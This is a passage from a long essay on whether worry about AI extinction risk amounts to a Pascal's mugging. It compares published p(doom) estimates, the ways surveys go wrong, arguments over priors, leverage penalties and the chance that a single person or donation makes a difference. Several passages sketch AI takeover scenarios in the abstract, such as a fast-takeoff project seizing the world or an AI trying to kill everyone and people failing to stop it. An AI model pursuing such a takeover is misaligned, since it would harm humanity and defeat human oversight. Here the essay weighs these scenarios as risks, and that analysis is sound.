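Public figures have given very different estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reports 99.99 percent from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, about 20 percent from Elon Musk, 10 to 25 percent from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and 10 to 20 percent from the Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton. Hinton added that anybody who gives such a number "is really just making a wild guess". Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent or more and calls that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026) reports that Turner, who used to work at Google DeepMind, told a summit in October 2026 that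 the chance of AI killing humanity within ten years was one in three. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists Karnofsky at 50 percent, although he had once called an argument for funding AI safety a Pascal's mugging.

Sceptics seldom give a number. Yann LeCun, who shared the award with Hinton and Bengio, considers doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" but doesn't say how likely he thinks a nuclear holocaust is. Shendruk's table of estimates lists Sam Altman of OpenAI at ">0%", which is consistent with both a substantial risk and the tiny probability in a Pascal's mugging.

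The lowest numerical estimates come from the 2022 tournament. Seven participants put the risk of extinction from AI at exactly zero. Among the rest, about 5% put it at roughly one in a million or less.

### One scale for all of them

A logarithmic scale, where each step is a factor of ten, makes it possible to compare numbers this far apart. Ten percent is one step below certainty, 1 percent is two steps below, and Pascal's probability that the mugger will keep his promise is sixteen steps below.

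| Estimate | Probability | Steps below certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy | 99.99% | 0.0 |
| Turner, within ten years | 1 in 3 | 0.5 |
| LEAP experts, 10% of people die by 2100, rapid progress | 10% | 1.0 |
| AI researchers, extinction or similar, no time limit | 5% | 1.3 |
| Tournament's AI specialists, extinction by 2100 | 3% | 1.5 |
| LEAP experts, 10% of people die by 2100, slow progress | 2% | 1.7 |
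| Tournament's superforecasters, extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 2.4 |
| LEAP experts, 10% of people die by 2030, slow progress | 0.08% | 3.1 |
| Low end of the tournament | about 1 in 1 million | 6.0 |
| Bostrom's mugger | 1 in 10 quadrillion | 16.0 |

The rows describe different outcomes and periods, so small differences between them mean little. But Turner's one in three is about 90 times the superforecasters' median, which is 38 trillion times the mugger's probability. In ratio terms, even the low end of the tournament is closer to Yampolskiy's estimate than to the mugger's probability.

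Ratios are the right way to compare these probabilities because expected value is probability multiplied by the size of the outcome. A critic could object that this choice of scale produces the result, since 0.38 percent and one in 10 quadrillion are both almost indistinguishable from zero on an ordinary scale from 0 to 100 percent. But a 0.38 percent chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to about 30 million expected deaths, which is alarming even without counting future generations, while the mugger's probability would give practically none.

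The forecasters near the bottom of the table put the risk at or below Lewis's threshold of one in a million, so they can call concern about AI a mugging without contradicting themselves. The seven who answered zero probably meant that the risk was too small to bother with, since a literal zero would be lower than the mugger's probability and would mean that no evidence could ever change their minds.

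In *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, Ozy Brennan uses everyday examples to show that a 1 percent chance is ordinary. It is about the chance that a person has celiac disease, and a little less than the chance that two people in a random group of four share a birthday. People plan around such chances without finding it paradoxical. A restaurant that serves a few hundred people a night, for example, should expect a few customers who can't eat wheat.

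Brennan also imagines asking people who work on sodium-ion batteries or malaria vaccines whether their technology will kill everyone. They would find the question absurd, and Brennan thinks most technologies do have only a Pascalian chance of causing extinction. It is unusual for people who build a technology to say that it might kill everybody, as some AI researchers do. Their saying so doesn't make it true, but it distinguishes AI from a random invention about which somebody has made up a disaster.

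### Why the numbers are hard to trust

The people who answer a survey can differ a lot from those who don't. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) put AI Impacts' question to the audience of a talk at Harvard in which Soares argued that advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. The survey offered ranges to choose from and told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, so the question was close to one about the baseline probability. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both before and after. Before the talk, the median answer was already in the range of 40 to 60 percent, about ten times the researchers' median. Much of that gap is probably due to who goes to such a talk.

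After about an hour, the median had risen to the 60 to 80 percent range. Of the 15 people who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. The newcomers weren't necessarily mistaken, since good arguments ought to change people's minds, but an estimate that sounds precise can depend on whom a person listened to that evening.

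Selection can also bias professionals' answers in either direction. AI safety attracts people who are already worried, but Kestin and Soares suggest that people who choose to work in AI more generally may be inclined to underestimate its dangers.

AI Impacts found that small changes of wording made little difference to the answers it got, but people often quote figures for quite different outcomes as if they were all p(doom). According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Amodei's 10 to 25 percent was for something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", and Bengio's 20 percent was for AI turning out "catastrophic". Neither phrase has to mean extinction. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that 272 experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10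 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. In that study, "catastrophic" could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in damage or the collapse of privacy, so the study is very weak evidence about the risk of extinction.

The format of a question also affects people's answers. When the tournament's organisers surveyed members of the public, people gave far lower estimates when asked for odds and given examples of rare events than when asked for percentages. Most opinion polls don't ask for numbers. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites a YouGov poll from October 2025 in which 53 percent of 1,770 American adults thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a September 2026 poll in which about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of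 this. These polls show that the worry is common, but "somewhat likely" could mean 5 percent to one person and 60 percent to another.

Estimates can also look more independent than they are. Brennan worries about groupthink, because 50 percent can seem moderate to someone whose friends all say 99. The tournament's organisers gave participants seven earlier estimates of the risk from AI, four of which were 5 percent. Some participants may have stayed close to that number without realising it.

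Kauk put AI Impacts' question to 241 AI language models from 33 developers. The median answer was 10 percent, and 90 percent of the models gave answers between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, a far narrower range than the human researchers gave. Eighteen percent of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk concludes that the models are probably repeating what people have written, including published polls. Treating their answers as 241 more opinions would count the same few sources many times. People who work in one field and read the same blogs may also repeat shared sources, though presumably to a lesser degree.

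### The objection that the numbers are too unreliable to use

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that probabilities of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. In a passage that Shendruk quotes, they write that forecasters "aren’t drawing on any special knowledge, evidence, or models" that would make their hunches better than anyone else's. Weather forecasts rely on physics and long records, Shendruk notes, and the odds of dying in a plane crash are based on a century of accidents, but forecasts of extinction from AI have no similar basis.

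That leaves judgment, and it is hard to show that anyone is good at judging this risk. Forecasting tournaments often use the Brier score, which squares the difference between the forecast and the result (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better. If an event doesn't happen, a forecast of 50 percent scores 0.25, a forecast of 1 percent scores 0.0001, and a forecast of one in a million scores practically zero. The last two scores are so close that a superforecaster could have an excellent record on elections and wars without being able to tell a 1 percent risk from a one in a million risk, a difference that matters greatly to the charge of Pascal's mugging.

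AI experts don't have a strong record either. As Shendruk notes, the researchers who ran the AI Impacts survey wrote that experts often forecast badly and that their respondents showed signs of this. Some recent forecasts were too cautious about the pace of progress. Kestin and Soares write that AI became good enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad more than a decade before forecasters had expected. In spring 2026, the LEAP panel predicted how long a software task AI could complete with 80 percent success by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The medians were between three and four hours, and a model passed the three-hour mark before the survey closed. If progress keeps outpacing the forecasts, LEAP's rapid scenario becomes more relevant than its slow one, and the panel's estimate of the risk by 2100 is five times higher in the rapid scenario.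 But forecasters who misjudge the pace of progress may also overestimate or underestimate the danger.

Carlsmith agrees with people who distrust all such forecasts that it is very hard to predict events decades away, but he points out that our actions often express bets about the future even when nobody states a forecast. A government deciding whether to let companies build more powerful AI is betting on whether the risk is acceptable, whichever way it decides. Stating a number at least lets other people see the bet and argue with it.

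Brennan goes further and argues that uncertainty about whether a technology will drive humanity extinct is enough to justify strict regulation. Polluters used to say that nobody was certain what acid rain or damage to the ozone layer would do, and Brennan thinks this was a bad reason to wait. The argument is persuasive when there is some evidence of danger, as there was in those cases. Without such evidence, it would justify strict regulation in response to almost any far-fetched story, since such a story can make almost anyone slightly uncertain. Strict regulation also has downsides, which can be uncertain too.

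Narayanan and Kapoor's objection doesn't rule out forecasting. Narayanan is one of Murphy's coauthors, and their panel mostly predicts things that people will be able to check within a few years. He can consistently think that these forecasts are worth collecting and that an estimate of the probability of extinction isn't worth much. His view is also compatible with policies that don't depend on such an estimate, such as requiring companies to report accidents.

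Calling the estimates unreliable is different from calling the risk tiny, and the two claims can even conflict. Suppose someone trusts none of the estimates and gives equal weight to sixteen possible risks, each a tenth of the one before, from 10 percent down to one in 10 quadrillion. The average is about 0.7 percent, and nine-tenths of it comes from the 10 percent figure. Equal weights are arbitrary, but many other weightings also give a fairly high average. Anyone who thinks there is even a 1 in 1,000 chance that 10 percent is right should put the risk at 1 in 10,000 or more. Someone would have to be more than 99.999 percent sure that 10 percent is wrong to put the risk below one in a million.

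A critic may refuse to average guesses in this way and say that there is no meaningful probability at all. That position is coherent, but someone who holds it can't also call the probability tiny. The critic could also object that the same averaging would justify paying the mugger, if somebody saw a 1 in 1,000 chance that 10 percent was the right probability that the mugger is honest. Nobody should give that figure so much weight, because we know a great deal about magic powers and about strangers who ask for money. A critic would need comparably strong reasons to dismiss the high estimates for AI with the same confidence.

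## Whether a very low probability can be argued for independently

Doctorow doubts the danger for reasons specific to AI. Others have offered general reasons for giving a tiny probability to dramatic claims about the future. If those general reasons are sound, a critic could dismiss the danger from AI without knowing much about AI.

### A low probability by default

The philosopher David Thorstad argues for a low starting probability in *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), a post on his blog Reflective Altruism. He is criticising longtermism, the view that improving the far future is among the most important things people can do now. Thorstad thinks the case for longtermism relies on strong claims about the future, including that AI poses a significant existential risk in the near term. He finds such claims implausible before anyone examines the evidence, and says that their supporters haven't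 produced enough evidence to make them plausible.

Supporters often reply that a claim deserves some serious probability, perhaps 1 percent, and that this is enough when so much is at stake. Thorstad calls this the "nontrivial probability gambit". His examples are Chappell's 1 percent chance of extremely high stakes and the 0.01 percent chance that Bentham's Bulldog gave to Bostrom's figure of 10^52 future people. He objects that neither writer offers much new evidence for the disputed claims.

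Anyone can answer a claim made without evidence by inventing another that points the other way. Thorstad calls this the "naming game", and a familiar example is the many-gods objection to Pascal's wager. He adds a "time of carols" hypothesis, on which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever, and a "time of Carol" hypothesis, on which a dictator named Carol tortures all living beings for a very long time. If Carol's reign had a 1 percent chance, it would be a strong reason to worry about humanity surviving. The sensible response is to say that the story is wildly implausible, not to invent a benevolent dictator named Darryl to balance her. Thorstad therefore concludes that people can't avoid arguing about how plausible each claim is.

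Thorstad also thinks most strong claims about the far future must have very low probabilities, because so many of them are incompatible with one another. If a million equally plausible claims are mutually exclusive, none can have a probability above one in a million. He wouldn't hesitate to give the time of carols a probability below 10^-100.

This argument is stronger against more detailed claims. In a lottery with a million tickets, each ticket has a one in a million chance of winning, but the chance that an even-numbered ticket wins is one in two. A story in which a particular company's AI kills everyone with a particular virus in 2041 is like a single ticket. "AI causes an existential catastrophe" covers a huge number of such stories, so counting the alternatives can't show that it is unlikely.

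David Mathers makes a similar point in a comment under the Reflective Altruism post. He thinks the time of carols is like predicting that Mars will have a crate-stacking robot nicknamed Carol in 2120, while the claims Thorstad attacks are more like predicting that it will have cars. Mathers adds that people have argued that existential risk is high today, whereas nobody has argued for the time of carols. He is still far from sure that Thorstad is wrong.

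Thorstad also warns about repeating the gambit. Giving a doubtful claim a 1 percent chance divides the expected value by 100, which removes two zeros. Bostrom's inputs gave 10^30 lives saved. If that calculation also depended on a dozen further claims about ethics, decision theory and space travel, each with an independent 1 percent chance, the result would lose 24 zeros, leaving a million lives. That is still a lot, but the combined probability, including those already in Bostrom's inputs, would be 10^-46. This is far smaller than the probability Bostrom's Pascal gave the mugger and well below the thresholds at which some philosophers would ignore it. People worried about the 8 billion people now alive don't need most of those claims, so the warning affects them much less.

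### The time of perils

Much of Thorstad's scepticism is about the time of perils hypothesis, often credited to Carl Sagan. It holds that existential risk will stay high for a few centuries and then become low, if humanity survives that long. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) uses a simple model to show why longtermists need this hypothesis.

Suppose that every century of human life has the same value, v, and that the risk of extinction in every century is r. The expected value of the future is then:

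v × (1 − r) ÷ r

If the risk is 20 percent every century, the expected value of the future is four centuries' worth. At 0.1 percent, it is nearly a thousand. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20 percent to 18, is worth only a tenth of a century, because humanity still faces a 20 percent risk in every later century. Cutting a 2 percent risk by a tenth is worth the same, because the smaller reduction protects a longer future.

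The answer changes if the danger soon passes. If the risk is 20 percent per century for two centuries and 0.1 percent per century afterwards, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries. If the later risk is 0.01 percent per century, the same cut is worth 160 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts 50 centuries, the gain falls back to about a tenth of a century, because humanity would almost certainly not survive that period.

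Thorstad thinks the hypothesis is probably false. He finds accounts of humanity becoming wiser too vague to support such a large drop in risk. An economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts that richer societies will spend more on safety, much as they do on the environment. Thorstad replies that the model treats consumption as the source of the danger, when the risks people worry about most come from new technology. Settling other planets would protect humanity against asteroids, but he doubts that it would do enough about dangers people create. He leaves aside the argument that advanced AI might end the dangerous period by managing the other risks, because it raises too many questions for one paper.

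None of this makes extinction less likely. The paper accepts a 20 percent risk this century for the sake of argument. In the Reflective Altruism post, Thorstad says it isn't obvious that people should give a probability of even 10^-15 to a version of the hypothesis that combines four claims:

- existential risk is now startlingly high, perhaps 10 to 20 percent this century
- it will drop quickly within a few centuries
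- the risk per century will fall by a factor of 10,000 or 100,000
- it will then stay low, with no exceptions, for something like a million or a billion years.

Only the claim that risk is now high concerns the present danger. If it has a 50 percent chance of being true, and each of the others has a 1 in 10,000 chance given the ones before it, the chance that all of them are true is one in 2 trillion, but the chance that risk is high today is still 50 percent. Thorstad's argument may therefore be a good reason not to multiply by septillions of future people, but it does not change p(doom).

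### Who has to give reasons

*Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* (Chappell 2025) started the exchange by objecting that it isn't enough for the time of perils hypothesis to be "probably false", because an unlikely hypothesis can still dominate an expected value. Thorstad's own model illustrates this. Suppose a reader gives a 1 percent chance to the version with two dangerous centuries and a later risk of 0.01 percent, and otherwise expects the risk to stay at 20 percent forever. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 0.01 × 160 + 0.99 × 0.1, or about 1.7 centuries, which is 17 times what it would be worth without the hypothesis.

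A commenter on Chappell's post argued that believers in a long future need tiny probabilities too. For humanity to last millions of years, the risk of extinction in each distant century must be tiny, and predicting that sounds overconfident. The commenter withdrew the argument after realising that the risk only has to fall slowly, to about 1 in N in the Nth century. Humanity would then have roughly a 1 in 1,000 chance of lasting 1,000 centuries and a one in a million chance of lasting a million centuries. These chances shrink slowly enough that the expected length of the future is infinite.

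Thorstad accused Chappell of manufacturing probabilities. Chappell replied in the comments on the Reflective Altruism post that he had only been explaining how expected value works, with 1 percent as an illustration. This is a fair description of what he wrote, but anyone who wants to act on the 1 percent figure will eventually have to defend it.

Chappell also thinks reasonable people can disagree about what is implausible to begin with. He reads Thorstad as assuming that nobody could possibly colonise other star systems in the next two thousand years, and he can't imagine being so confident about technology even a few centuries ahead. He says it is "just stacking the deck" to treat your own priors as justified by default and the other side's as unjustified until argued for at length. He does allow people to give vanishingly small probabilities to claims they sincerely find incredible, which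 is how he is inclined to dismiss Pascalian muggers.

Thorstad answered that he leaves his personal probabilities out of academic papers because his arguments don't support a particular one. He wrote that if he concluded that the time of perils hypothesis had a probability of around 10^-100, readers would rightly object that he hadn't adequately supported it. This matters for the mugging charge because he doesn't think his arguments establish a tiny probability, though they may make somebody less confident in a claim about the future.

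He added that almost all of his academic readers find the claims he criticises even less plausible than he does. One editor rejected a paper of his partly because they worried that publishing a criticism would make its targets look respectable. Mathers doubts that the profession is so dismissive, since leading philosophy journals regularly publish longtermist work. Mathers guesses that most philosophers have no idea how plausible the time of perils is, beyond thinking it quite unlikely.

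People who put a number on the risk from AI normally have to support it, whether they say 10 percent or one in a billion. A listener who accepts neither figure doesn't have to give reasons yet, but also has no grounds for calling the worry a Pascal's mugging.

The listener may still have to make a decision. Price compares this to the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, when engineers warned of a disaster without large statistical trials to draw on. NASA had to launch or wait, and Price argues that in such cases people have to work with imprecise, disputed probabilities based on expert judgment. The engineers were better placed than people who warn about AI, because they were worried about a particular part and had seen damage to it on earlier flights. But Carlsmith pointed out that a government that waits for proof that AI is dangerous is also making a bet.

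### Lowering the probability as the stakes rise

A mugger gains nothing by promising more if a claim starts out less likely the more people it would let you affect. Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Muggle* calls this rule a "leverage penalty" and discusses a reason for it that the economist Robin Hanson suggested.

If one of a building's 1,000 residents has the only key to the fire escape, a resident who knows nothing else about the key has a 1 in 1,000 chance of holding it. With N residents, the chance is 1/N and N lives depend on the key holder, so the expected number of lives that depend on any one resident is always 1.

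Someone who applies the rule too rigidly can't learn from evidence. Yudkowsky imagines a mugger who promises to save a googolplex of lives (a 1 followed by 10^100 zeros). When the victim refuses, the mugger tears open the sky. The victim still refuses, because nothing a human brain could experience would be strong enough evidence to overcome odds of a googolplex to one. A few days later, a colleague shows the victim a simple theory of dark energy that fits all the data. The victim rejects it too, because it would allow our descendants to create a googolplex of people, and the victim believes nobody on Earth could have that much influence. Yudkowsky calls this person a Pascal's Muggle, after the people without magic in Harry Potter.

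A person who accepts the penalty can still respond to evidence. If the torn sky is a billion times more likely when the mugger is honest, the probability rises from 1 in N to a billion in N. The expected number of lives saved rises from one to a billion, so the victim should pay the five dollars while still believing that the mugger is almost certainly lying. Yudkowsky is uneasy about paying while holding that belief, and in the same situation he would conclude that his original odds had been wrong. But he couldn't think of a better rule than a leverage penalty combined with the usual penalty for complicated hypotheses.

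The numbers for existential risk are much smaller. Yudkowsky supposes, very loosely, that the reachable universe could support 10^80 centuries of life and that its fate depends on the 10^11 humans who have lived so far. He puts the prior probability of being one of those humans at around 10^-68. Overcoming that prior takes about 226 bits of evidence. Each bit is an observation twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, so 226 bits multiply the odds by 2^226, or roughly 10^68. Yudkowsky thinks looking around a room is enough, because so few of the lives in such a universe would include the experience of being an early human on Earth. If future civilisations simulate their ancestors in large numbers, that experience would be more common and therefore weaker evidence.

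The leverage penalty gives no reason to think extinction is less likely. It lowers the probability that someone controls the fate of many others, and a person can die in an extinction without having such control. The penalty does apply to the claim that people alive today control the fate of 10^52 successors. But doubting that claim is no reason to think humanity is safer, because one way the claim could be false is that humanity dies out soon and those successors never exist.

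The penalty also applies to anyone who expects to help save the world. Suppose 10,000 of the 10^11 humans so far will make a major contribution to preventing extinction. The prior chance of being one of them is one in 10 million, which takes about 23 more bits of evidence to overcome. Yudkowsky suggests that the experience of donating to an existential risk charity could supply this evidence. This seems too easy, since a receipt shows that somebody gave money but not that the charity's project will succeed.

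### Discounting rough estimates

Karnofsky reaches a similar result by asking how reliable an estimate is. He explains his Bayesian adjustment in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), using the website BeerAdvocate. The site treats every beer as if it had ten extra reviews with the average score of 3.66. With v real reviews that average R, the beer's score is:

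(v × R + 10 × 3.66) ÷ (v + 10)

A beer with three five-star reviews gets a score of 3.97, and one with a hundred gets 4.88. Three reviews are weak evidence, so the first beer's score stays close to the average.

Karnofsky discounts the mugger's offer as one would discount a beer's rating based on almost no reviews. His bell-curve prior moves the estimate of the offer's value toward zero. Because larger claims are likely to have larger errors, the offer is worth less as the mugger promises more. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, worked out the mathematics behind this at GiveWell's request.

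Karnofsky's adjustment applies to the value of an action, not the size of a danger, but someone could apply the same method to the probability of extinction, using a logarithmic scale. Suppose the prior is centred on one in a billion, an expert estimates 10 percent, and the two are equally uncertain. The adjusted figure is halfway between them on that scale, at 1 in 100,000, though the average over all the possibilities would be higher. The midpoint is still ten times Lewis's threshold of one in a million, and it is that low mainly because the prior was so low.

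GiveWell admits that priors are hard to justify. BeerAdvocate gives no formal reason for adding ten average reviews instead of one or a hundred, and Karnofsky recalls that its rankings shifted dramatically when it changed the number. For charities, it isn't clear which average to use, and the same is true of AI. A critic could compare AI with all new technologies, almost none of which could kill everyone, or with the arrival of a more capable species, which has often gone badly for the others.

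### When the argument for a low number is wrong

Suppose a critic has a detailed argument that the risk from AI is one in a billion. The argument might contain a mistake, and the chance of a mistake could easily be much greater than one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for this:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Here X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound. P(X | A) is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound, and P(X | not A) is the probability if it isn't. Suppose the argument has a 1 percent chance of being flawed, and the risk is 1 percent if it is:

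- Sound argument: 0.99 × one in a billion = about one in a billion
- Flawed argument: 0.01 × 0.01 = 1 in 10,000

The total is just over 1 in 10,000, or about 100,000 times the critic's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

Ord and colleagues were writing about the Large Hadron Collider, which some people feared would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10^-40 at an Oxford conference. It is hard to believe that any human argument is reliable enough to support a number that small.

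Even careful people make mistakes fairly often. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers if every journal got as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many papers have flaws that don't require retraction. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 knew that lives depended on their calculation, but they predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because their model left out the decay of one of the particles involved.

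The formula also lowers very high estimates. If Yampolskiy's case for a 99.99 percent risk has a 10 percent chance of being flawed, and the risk is 5 percent if it is flawed, the overall estimate falls to about 90 percent.

A critic can answer that both 1 percent figures need support. Retractions and similar records give some support for the chance of a flaw, although they are weak evidence about arguments on AI in particular. The risk *if* the argument is flawed is harder to estimate, as Ord and colleagues concede. In the collider's case, they thought it would be overly bold to set this risk below 0.15 percent without a substantive argument. A critic could equally ask for an argument before setting it as high as 1 percent, since a flaw in a proof that a collider is safe doesn't show that the collider is dangerous.

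Their own history of an earlier collider, at Brookhaven in New York, supports the critic here. The collider ran for five years on the basis of a safety argument that had a significant gap. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom repaired the argument and still concluded that the risk from accelerators was less than one in a trillion per year.

The result depends heavily on the inputs, as these examples show. Each starts with an argument that the risk is one in a billion.

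| Chance that the argument is flawed | Risk if it is flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 91 million |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | about 1 in 1 million |
| 1% | 1% | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | 5% | about 1 in 200 |

The row with two figures of 0.1 percent is an example from Ord and colleagues. They point out that their own reasoning might also be wrong. But someone who thinks there is a 90 percent chance that it is wrong should still raise the estimate from one in a billion to about one in 10 million.

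The possibility of error can't raise every probability, though. In *Pascal's Muggle*, a mugger asks whether Yudkowsky's error-prone brain could be certain enough to refuse. Yudkowsky admits that it couldn't, but replies that if he raised the probability of every strange claim for this reason, his probabilities would add up to more than 1. If a million incompatible stories each got a 1 in 10,000 chance, the total would be 100. A hypothesis needs something in its favor before the chance of a mistake becomes a reason to worry about it. Ord and colleagues say something similar about dropping a pencil. There is no plausible way for this to destroy the world, so *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it.

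AI differs from the pencil because researchers have described ways it could kill everyone, and some of the people building it believe them. A reader who discards the critic's argument is left with whatever else they know, including the AI researchers' median estimate of 5 percent. They may have good reasons to distrust that figure and choose a lower one, but they would need another strong argument to get down to one in a million.

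### How low a critic can go

Hanson, who proposed the leverage penalty, also makes a separate argument about AI based on history. Hanania reports in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* that Hanson puts the chance of a fast AI takeoff ending the world at less than 1 percent. In this scenario, a single project that hardly anyone has noticed improves so quickly that it takes over the world before others can react, and its goals change radically along the way. Hanson argues that innovations have nearly always brought modest improvements in particular areas. He adds that companies are already more capable than any individual and can improve themselves, yet none has taken over the world.

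This argument isn't circular, and it gives a critic a good reason to use a low number. But "less than 1 percent" could mean 0.9 percent, which is 9,000 times Lewis's threshold. The estimate also covers only a sudden takeover. Hanson expects that artificial life will eventually conquer the Earth and that its values will be quite unlike ours. He disagrees with Yudkowsky mostly about how soon and how abruptly this will happen.

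A comparison with natural disasters suggests that a much lower estimate would be hard to defend. In *The Precipice*, Ord estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century from natural causes such as asteroids, volcanoes and diseases, a figure that Thorstad quotes. If Ord is right, a critic who puts the risk from AI this century below one in a million must think AI is less than a hundredth as dangerous as all natural causes combined. That could be true, but the critic would have to explain why.

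The physicists Giddings and Mangano, whose work on the newer collider Ord and colleagues praise, show how somebody can defend a very low probability. They gave several arguments, so that if one failed the next would still apply. They argued that any tiny black holes the collider made would evaporate. Any that didn't would threaten the Earth only if they could shed their electric charge, which known physics suggests they couldn't. Even if they could, any able to swallow the Earth quickly would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

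A critic of AI risk could try the same approach. Suppose the critic is 99 percent sure that no AI this century will be capable of killing everyone, 99 percent sure that such an AI wouldn't try, and 99 percent sure that people would stop it if it did. If these judgments are independent, the risk is one in a million. They probably aren't independent, because a critic who has underestimated how capable AI can become may also have overestimated people's ability to stop it. If people really have a 50 percent chance of stopping it, the risk is 1 in 20,000. The critic also has no evidence like the old stars, since nobody can observe other civilizations that built such machines and survived.

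The general arguments about priors and leverage don't give a figure for the baseline risk. With Hanson's historical argument and some confidence in human institutions, a critic can reasonably defend an estimate below 1 percent, perhaps as low as 1 in 10,000. To defend an estimate below one in a million, where Lewis would start to worry about a Pascal's mugging, the critic would need several strong arguments about AI itself that are unlikely to fail together.

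## The chance that one person's effort makes a difference

Critics who can't show that the probability of an AI catastrophe is below one in a million can still call AI risk a Pascal's mugging. They can grant that AI has a 10 percent or even a 50 percent chance of killing everyone, and argue that a person who gives up a career or a lot of money to prevent it is still falling for a Pascal's mugging, because one person will almost certainly change nothing.

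### God's coin

Thornley's April 2026 story of God's coin is about this version of the charge. In it, everyone has a 50 percent chance of going to hell, and a stranger offers to fix the coin toss in exchange for a wallet. Thornley puts the chance that the stranger is telling the truth at "1 in a bajillion". The stranger points out that the coin will decide the fate of 10 bajillion people.

If a bajillion is a quadrillion, the sum is:

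difference-making probability = 0.5 × one in a quadrillion = one in 2 quadrillion

The 0.5 is the chance that the coin would otherwise have landed tails. With 10 quadrillion people waiting, handing over the wallet saves five of them from hell on average, but most people would still keep it.

If hell were certain instead of 50 percent likely, handing over the wallet would be only twice as likely to make a difference, so pointing to a high p(doom) does little to strengthen the stranger's case.

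One reader said they might just hand over the wallet in a situation that crazy. After Thornley questioned this, the reader agreed that the offer would still be a mugging if the threat were an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting Earth.

Another reader defended the usual reply, saying that in their experience people who point to a high p(doom) are mostly arguing about what governments should do, and take it for granted that a government could reduce the risk. Thornley accepted this for governments, but thought the assumption that one person could reduce the risk was "way too doubtful to leave implicit". Thornley had mostly heard the reply from people trying to reassure individuals who feared they were being mugged into working on AI safety.

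### What a career might do

In 2015, Rob Wiblin tried to show that the chance is small but not absurdly so. He described what a person working on AI safety might believe:

- There is a 10 percent chance that people create a superintelligence within 100 years.
- There is a 30 percent chance that they can solve the safety problem if they work on it harder and earlier.
- A team of five, working on it for the rest of their careers, raises the chance of solving it by a hundredth of that 30 percent.

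Multiplying the three gives the team a 0.03 percent chance of making the difference. Each member's share is 0.006 percent, or about 1 in 17,000. The calculation does not use an enormous future population.

Wiblin invited readers to dispute the figures, and two of them now look out of date. He justified the last one by noting that five people would add 20 percent to the effort under way, which implies a field of only about 25 people. If the field were a hundred times larger and each newcomer mattered a hundredth as much, the overall chance would fall to 1 in 1.7 million. His 10 percent chance of superintelligence arriving within a century also now seems very low. Changing it to 80 percent raises the overall chance to about 1 in 210,000.

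Wiblin had been less optimistic in *If elections aren't a Pascal's mugging, existential risk shouldn't be either* (2012). He put a campaign volunteer's chance of swinging a US presidential election at between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million, and guessed that a talented person who devoted their life to averting a global catastrophe had a chance ten or a hundred times lower. That comes to between 1 in a million and 1 in a billion. The chance in his 2015 example, which is also not a measurement, is at least 60 times higher.

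Thornley thinks one person's chance is high enough for a different reason. Almost anyone is at most about four steps away from presidents and the heads of AI companies, and can influence them through a chain of people. But the result depends heavily on how often people persuade each other. A message that must pass through four steps arrives one time in 10,000 if each step works one time in ten, and one time in 100 million if each works one time in a hundred. The president still has to act on it. A persistent person can try many routes, though, and another reader of Thornley's post thought policymakers were fairly easy to reach.

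### What a donation might do

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill estimate how much spending could reduce the risk from AI. They admit that there is no hard quantitative evidence, so they use figures they consider very cautious. They assume that AI has at least a 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe as bad as extinction over the coming century, and that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would prevent it in at least 1 percent of the cases where it would otherwise happen. On these figures, the $1 billion has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting such a catastrophe.

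A gift of $10,000 is a hundred-thousandth of $1 billion. If its effect is proportional, it has a 1 in 10 billion chance. (The paper has "$10 billion" at this step, apparently by mistake, since the sum only works with $1 billion.)

The effect of a donation may not be proportional to its size. A research group that needs $1 million to start gets little from the first $10,000. Greaves and MacAskill think it is more likely that each later dollar does less, because donors tend to fund the best projects first. They also say that their argument depends crucially on the problem being neglected. When they wrote, the only major foundation focused on it spent less than $30 million a year.

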